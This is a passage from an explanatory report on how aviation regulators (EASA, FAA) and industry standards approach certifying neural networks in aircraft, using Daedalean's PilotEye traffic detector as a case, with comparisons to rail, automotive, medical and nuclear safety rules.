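| Generalisation | A numerical limit on how much worse the model does on new data, confirmed on the test set | A good average can hide a rare group on which the model always fails |
| Stability | Small changes to the training data or to an input have only small effects | A wrong answer can be stable |
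| Robustness | Adequate performance in adverse conditions, including edge and corner cases | Nobody may have listed the condition that matters |
| Intended function | Tests based on the model's requirements | A requirement may be missing |

Christensen and colleagues read the concept paper as requiring evidence of stability and robustness across the entire operational design domain. On their reading, statistical testing alone is not enough, because no finite test set can establish correctness over a large input space. They could meet this requirement for their collision-avoidance system by running the network at every grid point, but no known method meets it for camera input.

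EASA acknowledges this gap. Issue 02 lists "anticipated" means of meeting the objectives, which EASA expects to complete using industry standards, real certification projects and research such as MLEAP, a project on generalisation, data quality and robustness. EASA has therefore told applicants what to show, but no one yet knows how to show all of it.

### On the aircraft and in service

Converting a model to run on flight hardware can change its outputs. Suppose a detector reports an aircraft when its score is above 0.5, and engineers save memory by rounding scores to the nearest 1/128. A score of 0.503 becomes exactly 0.5, so the detector no longer reports the aircraft. EASA asks developers to identify such changes and to repeat the performance, stability and robustness checks on the converted model. Engineers develop the surrounding code under DO-178C.

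The last step continues after approval. Developers decide in advance which data the aircraft will record and which results would show that their assumptions no longer hold. In a paper for a September conference of aviation authorities, EASA (2026) suggests that regulators ask how a company will detect falling performance, changes in the data and unexpected behaviour.

A fleet of a thousand light aircraft, each flying 300 hours a year, would produce 300,000 hours of data annually. But failures of a traffic detector are hard to see in the recordings. If the system misses a glider and the pilot misses it too, the flight usually ends normally and nobody reports anything. Developers would have to check a sample of the video with other sensors or human reviewers to estimate how often this happens.

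### What is binding at the end of 2026

A special condition is an extra requirement that an authority sets for one project when its existing rules don't fit a new feature. EASA says it already applies its first two concept papers to certification projects through special conditions, so an objective that isn't binding on the industry as a whole can still be a condition of approval for one applicant.

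EASA published its first proposed regulatory text on AI, NPA 2025-07, in November 2025 in response to the European Union's AI Act. The Act requires the authorities to take its duties for high-risk systems into account when they write aviation rules, but does not apply those duties directly to aircraft. Halldale's *Navigating the Runway* describes the proposed requirements as not tied to any particular technology. They cover assurance, human factors and ethics for Level 1 and Level 2 systems. Unmanned Airspace reported that EASA planned a second proposal for 2026 to build this general framework into the rules for each part of aviation. According to AVweb's *EASA Prepares for More AI in the Cockpit*, EASA had not answered the comments on the first proposal or published the second by 10 September 2026.

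In June, EASA (2026) released a draft of Issue 03 of the concept paper. The draft adds Level 3, "advanced automation", in which the human user may be remote or absent, and extends the guidance to symbolic AI and reinforcement learning.

Reinforcement learning will need different data checks. A reinforcement learning model learns by trial and error, usually in a simulator, and its own actions determine which situations it encounters. There may be no fixed set of labelled examples to inspect, so a reviewer has to examine the simulator, the reward and the situations that training reached. A reviewer of KataGo might have noticed how rarely its training reached ring positions.

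Industry is writing its own standard, named both ARP6983 and ED-324, through a joint committee of SAE International, an engineering standards body, and EUROCAE, its European counterpart for aviation electronics. SAE International and EUROCAE's *ARP6983 / ED-324* (2025), the committee's presentation to the FAA, reports about 1,800 comments on an early ballot and a publication target of June 2026. EUROCAE's *WG-114*, the committee's web page, still lists the standard as a draft, with a new target of 31 December 2026. Supporting material and an analysis of reinforcement learning are planned for June 2027.

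| Document | Status | Legal force |
|---|---|---|
| EASA concept paper, Issue 02 | Published March 2024 | None by itself; can bind one project through a special condition |
| EASA concept paper, Issue 03 | Draft; comments closed 12 August 2026 | None |
| NPA 2025-07 | Proposal; comments closed March 2026 | None yet |
| Second EASA proposal | Planned for 2026; unpublished in September | None |
| ARP6983 / ED-324 | Draft | Voluntary; an authority could later accept it as a way to comply |
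| FAA roadmap | Published 2024 | None; it sets out plans and principles |
| FAA issue papers | Written for individual projects | Apply to that project |

The general safety rules apply to a system whether or not it contains a trained model. The system must do what it is designed to do, and the more serious the consequences of a failure, the rarer that failure must be.

### The FAA's case-by-case approach

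The FAA's *Roadmap for Artificial Intelligence Safety Assurance* starts from those general rules, which the FAA expects to be adequate for trained models because they specify results rather than methods. The agency considers its detailed guidance on software and complex hardware inadequate, partly because a neural network can't meet the traceability requirements.

The FAA works with individual companies and sets out what it expects of each in an issue paper, rather than writing one framework first. It wants to gain experience with lower-risk uses before moving to higher-risk ones. The roadmap suggests that level D may be enough for a small drone, even for a system whose failure could cause loss of control. Networks could therefore have full control of drones long before they have any control of airliners.

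Case-by-case work keeps the rules tied to real products, but issue papers often contain a company's confidential information, so other applicants may learn little from them. The FAA holds open technical meetings partly to share what it has learned.

The roadmap also distinguishes *learned* AI, which stays fixed in service, from *learning* AI, which keeps changing while people use it. A developer can verify a learned model before installing it, and any retrained version has to go through safety assurance too. A learning system would create new versions in flight that nobody had checked, so engineers would have to show that the learning process could not make the system unsafe. The FAA treats this as a research problem that may need new regulations, such as repeated certification.

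The distinction is useful, but a fixed network can have hidden failures too. The FAA acknowledges that engineers may be unable to identify how a network could go wrong, which makes it hard to list its failure modes and their effects. The agency proposes extensive stress testing of the component, the system and the aircraft.

The FAA has moved closer to EASA's methods without adopting them. In 2022 it published a report on flight tests of a landing-guidance network, conducted with Daedalean. The report examined whether the W-shaped process could meet its aims. A June 2026 report sponsored by the FAA still called for new AI-specific standards. That month the two authorities agreed to hold regular leadership reviews of certification and flight-deck automation, according to Ryan (2026), in *FAA, EASA To Streamline Advanced Aviation Approvals*.

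### Daedalean's traffic detector

PilotEye, which Daedalean developed with the American avionics maker Avidyne, is the most advanced public test of these ideas. It uses a neural network to identify other aircraft in camera images for the pilot, including gliders and drones that carry no transponder. According to Daedalean's *Behind the Scenes*, Avidyne applied for FAA approval in December 2021, with EASA reviewing the system at the same time. By April 2022 both authorities had issued project-specific documents on how to assess it.

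Daedalean sought level C for PilotEye. It collected data on flights over deserts, mountains and other terrain in Europe and the United States. Bas Gouverneur, then the chief executive, said in *Inside Daedalean's push to certify machine learning avionics for the eVTOL era* (Scerri, 2025) that the company verified the network on a separate data set and then locked it. Because the network is locked, PilotEye is a learned system in the FAA's terms.

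The expected approval date kept getting later. An early Daedalean roadmap gave 2023 for the traffic detector and 2024 for a level B system that could land an aircraft in an emergency. Warwick's *Machine Learning Advances Toward Certification For Cockpit Use* (2024) reported that Daedalean expected approval for PilotEye by the end of 2024 or early in 2025. In June 2025, AIN's *Situational Intelligence Empowering Pilots, Enabling Uncrewed Flight* gave the end of 2025. EASA's AI programme manager, Guillaume Soudain, later mentioned early 2026 for a traffic detector, according to CAPA's *EASA opens consultation on artificial intelligence concept paper*.

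AOPA, the American pilots' association, reports in *Daedalean PilotEye* that the project had passed two of four audits by mid-2025 and that the third was due to begin that summer. In a conventional software project, the first two audits cover planning and development, and the third covers verification. If the authorities followed that order, they had not yet finished judging the verification evidence, which matters most for hidden failures.

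In January 2026 the European defence company Destinus (2026) completed its purchase of Daedalean for 180 million Swiss francs. Gouverneur became its chief military programme officer. Destinus said civil work would continue. In its announcement, it called Daedalean's technology "certified" but named no certificate. No civil approval appears to have followed by early December 2026.

The delay doesn't show that the detector is unsafe, because the authorities were developing their methods while they assessed it, and a change of owner can slow any project. But nobody has published an approval, so outsiders can't yet say what evidence was enough for one. Dubois reports in *EASA Closes In On First AI System Certifications* that, before traffic detection, EASA might approve a system that warns pilots of a likely runway overrun.

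### Level C and the levels above it

Research prototypes have gone further than approved products. *Runway Sign Classifier* (2023), by Konstantin Dmitriev and colleagues, describes a system that reads airport signs. The team had earlier designed it to meet level D, and raised it to level C by using two different networks and comparing their answers. Conventional aviation practice can allow this if the two networks fail independently.

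Luettig and colleagues' doubts about proving such independence apply here. EASA has also said it does not expect to allow a reduced assurance level for parts of a machine-learning component. The runway-sign study is therefore better evidence of a possible route to level C in the United States than in Europe. No authority has approved the system.

For levels A and B, neither authority has accepted a general way to show that a trained network complies. EASA's concept papers anticipate limits on applications at these levels until there is more experience. SAE International and EUROCAE state that developers may not use the draft industry standard if the safety assessment calls for anything above level C. The standard also covers only models that learned from labelled data before installation, and it leaves out information security and human factors.

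Systems with a complete table of correct answers are the most promising exception. Christensen and colleagues describe earlier work that used the draft standard's objectives to make a full certification argument for a collision-avoidance network with stored corrections. The argument, which relies on exact agreement with the table, is technically strong, but the first issue of the standard would not cover this system because a wrong advisory could be catastrophic.

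In its roadmap, the FAA cites ACAS X as an example of a high-consequence system produced by machine learning. But engineers can examine the ACAS X table one entry at a time, so the FAA's acceptance of it is little help to someone seeking approval for a neural network that processes camera images.

### Factories, railways, roads, hospitals and reactors

IEC 61508, the basic international standard for safety-related electronics in industry, grades functions by safety integrity level, from 1 to 4 (strictest). In its 2010 edition, a table of software techniques marks "artificial intelligence – fault correction" as not recommended at levels 2 to 4. The European railway software standard EN 50128 also advises against it at the higher levels. The IEC entry concerns programs that diagnose and correct faults, so applying it to a neural network that processes camera images takes some interpretation.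 A developer may still use a technique marked "not recommended" after justifying it to the assessor.

ISO/IEC TR 5469, a technical report from 2024, sorts AI components into three classes: those that existing safety standards can cover, those for which extra methods could fill the gaps, and those for which no adequate method is known. A small network that can be checked against a table that gives the right answer for every input could therefore fall into a different class from a pedestrian detector.

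Standards for road vehicles address hidden failures more directly. ISO 21448 (2022) covers harm that a vehicle can cause when nothing has broken, for example when low sun blinds a camera working as designed. It divides situations by whether they are hazardous and whether developers know about them. Under the standard, developers reduce known hazards by changing the design, and search for unknown ones until they can argue that the remaining risk is acceptable. ISO/PAS 8800 (2024) adds guidance on training data, model development, the safety argument and monitoring in use.

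These are mostly voluntary. American federal regulators do not approve a car's perception network before it goes on sale, and they rely heavily on recalls after a problem appears. This allowed Waymo to collect evidence from hundreds of millions of miles of driving, which no aviation applicant has, but it did so on roads shared with the public.

A 2022 US law lets manufacturers of medical devices ask the Food and Drug Administration to approve a plan for future changes together with the device. The plan describes the changes, the tests and pass marks for each, and the possible harms. The manufacturer can then make any change that fits the plan without a new application. A manufacturer could retrain a hospital model on data from newer patients this way, whereas the FAA expects safety assurance for each new version of a model used in aircraft. The weak point is the choice of tests, because if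 the plan checks only average accuracy, an update could make the model worse for a small group of patients and still pass.

Nuclear regulators in Canada, Britain and the United States published a joint paper in 2024, *Considerations for Developing Artificial Intelligence Systems in Nuclear Applications*. They judge a proposed use by the consequences of failure and by how much the system does without human involvement. They favour designing the plant so that it stays safe if the AI component fails. The paper is advisory and does not change any licensing rules.

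### Does following the process make a hidden failure less likely?

A team could meet every learning-assurance objective, with representative data, an excellent test score and complete records, and still deliver a network that is wrong in some region of its inputs, like the one in the three-unit example. Critics can fairly say that such evidence gives no useful upper bound on how often a hidden failure will occur.

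Supporters can answer that DO-178C sets no such limit for code either, and that certified 787s had the 248-day counter bug. It would be inconsistent to reject learning assurance only because it can't produce a number that aviation regulators have never required for software.

Process evidence supports a stronger claim about code than about a network. Reviewers of code examine the software that will fly, which gives some support to the claim that it has no faults. In learning assurance, reviewers examine the data, the training and a sample of the model's answers. Nobody can claim that a camera network with known errors has no faults, so the safety case depends entirely on how often the errors occur and whether the rest of the system can handle them.

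In their draft industry standard, SAE International and EUROCAE say that a deployed model is software, so it is either "correct and qualified" or "incorrect and not qualified". They also say that safety in machine learning means meeting stated performance thresholds with an accepted level of error. Both can be true only if "correct" means that the model makes no more mistakes than its requirements allow, so a correct model may still fail to warn a pilot of a glider.

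If the case depends on a failure rate, testing can supply part of the evidence at level C. For large aircraft, regulators allow a major failure, the kind usually associated with level C, about once in 100,000 flight hours. By the 3/n rule, 300,000 representative hours without such a failure would support that rate. A fleet could fly that many hours in a year, and recorded flights could supply some of them, if the engineers had an independent way to find the mistakes. The same rule requires 30 million hours for a hazardous failure and 3 billion for a catastrophic one.

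This justifies the limit at level C better than caution about a new technology does. Measurements can make up for some of what reviewers can't see inside a network, but only up to that level. At levels A and B, the argument would have to rest mostly on the process, without a service record to support it.

Researchers could test whether learning assurance reduces failures. Several teams would build the same detector, some meeting all the learning-assurance objectives and some following ordinary good practice. The researchers would then search all the detectors for failures on flights that none of the teams had seen. This trial would cost much less than the same comparison for DO-178C, because rebuilding a network is much cheaper than rebuilding a flight-control system.
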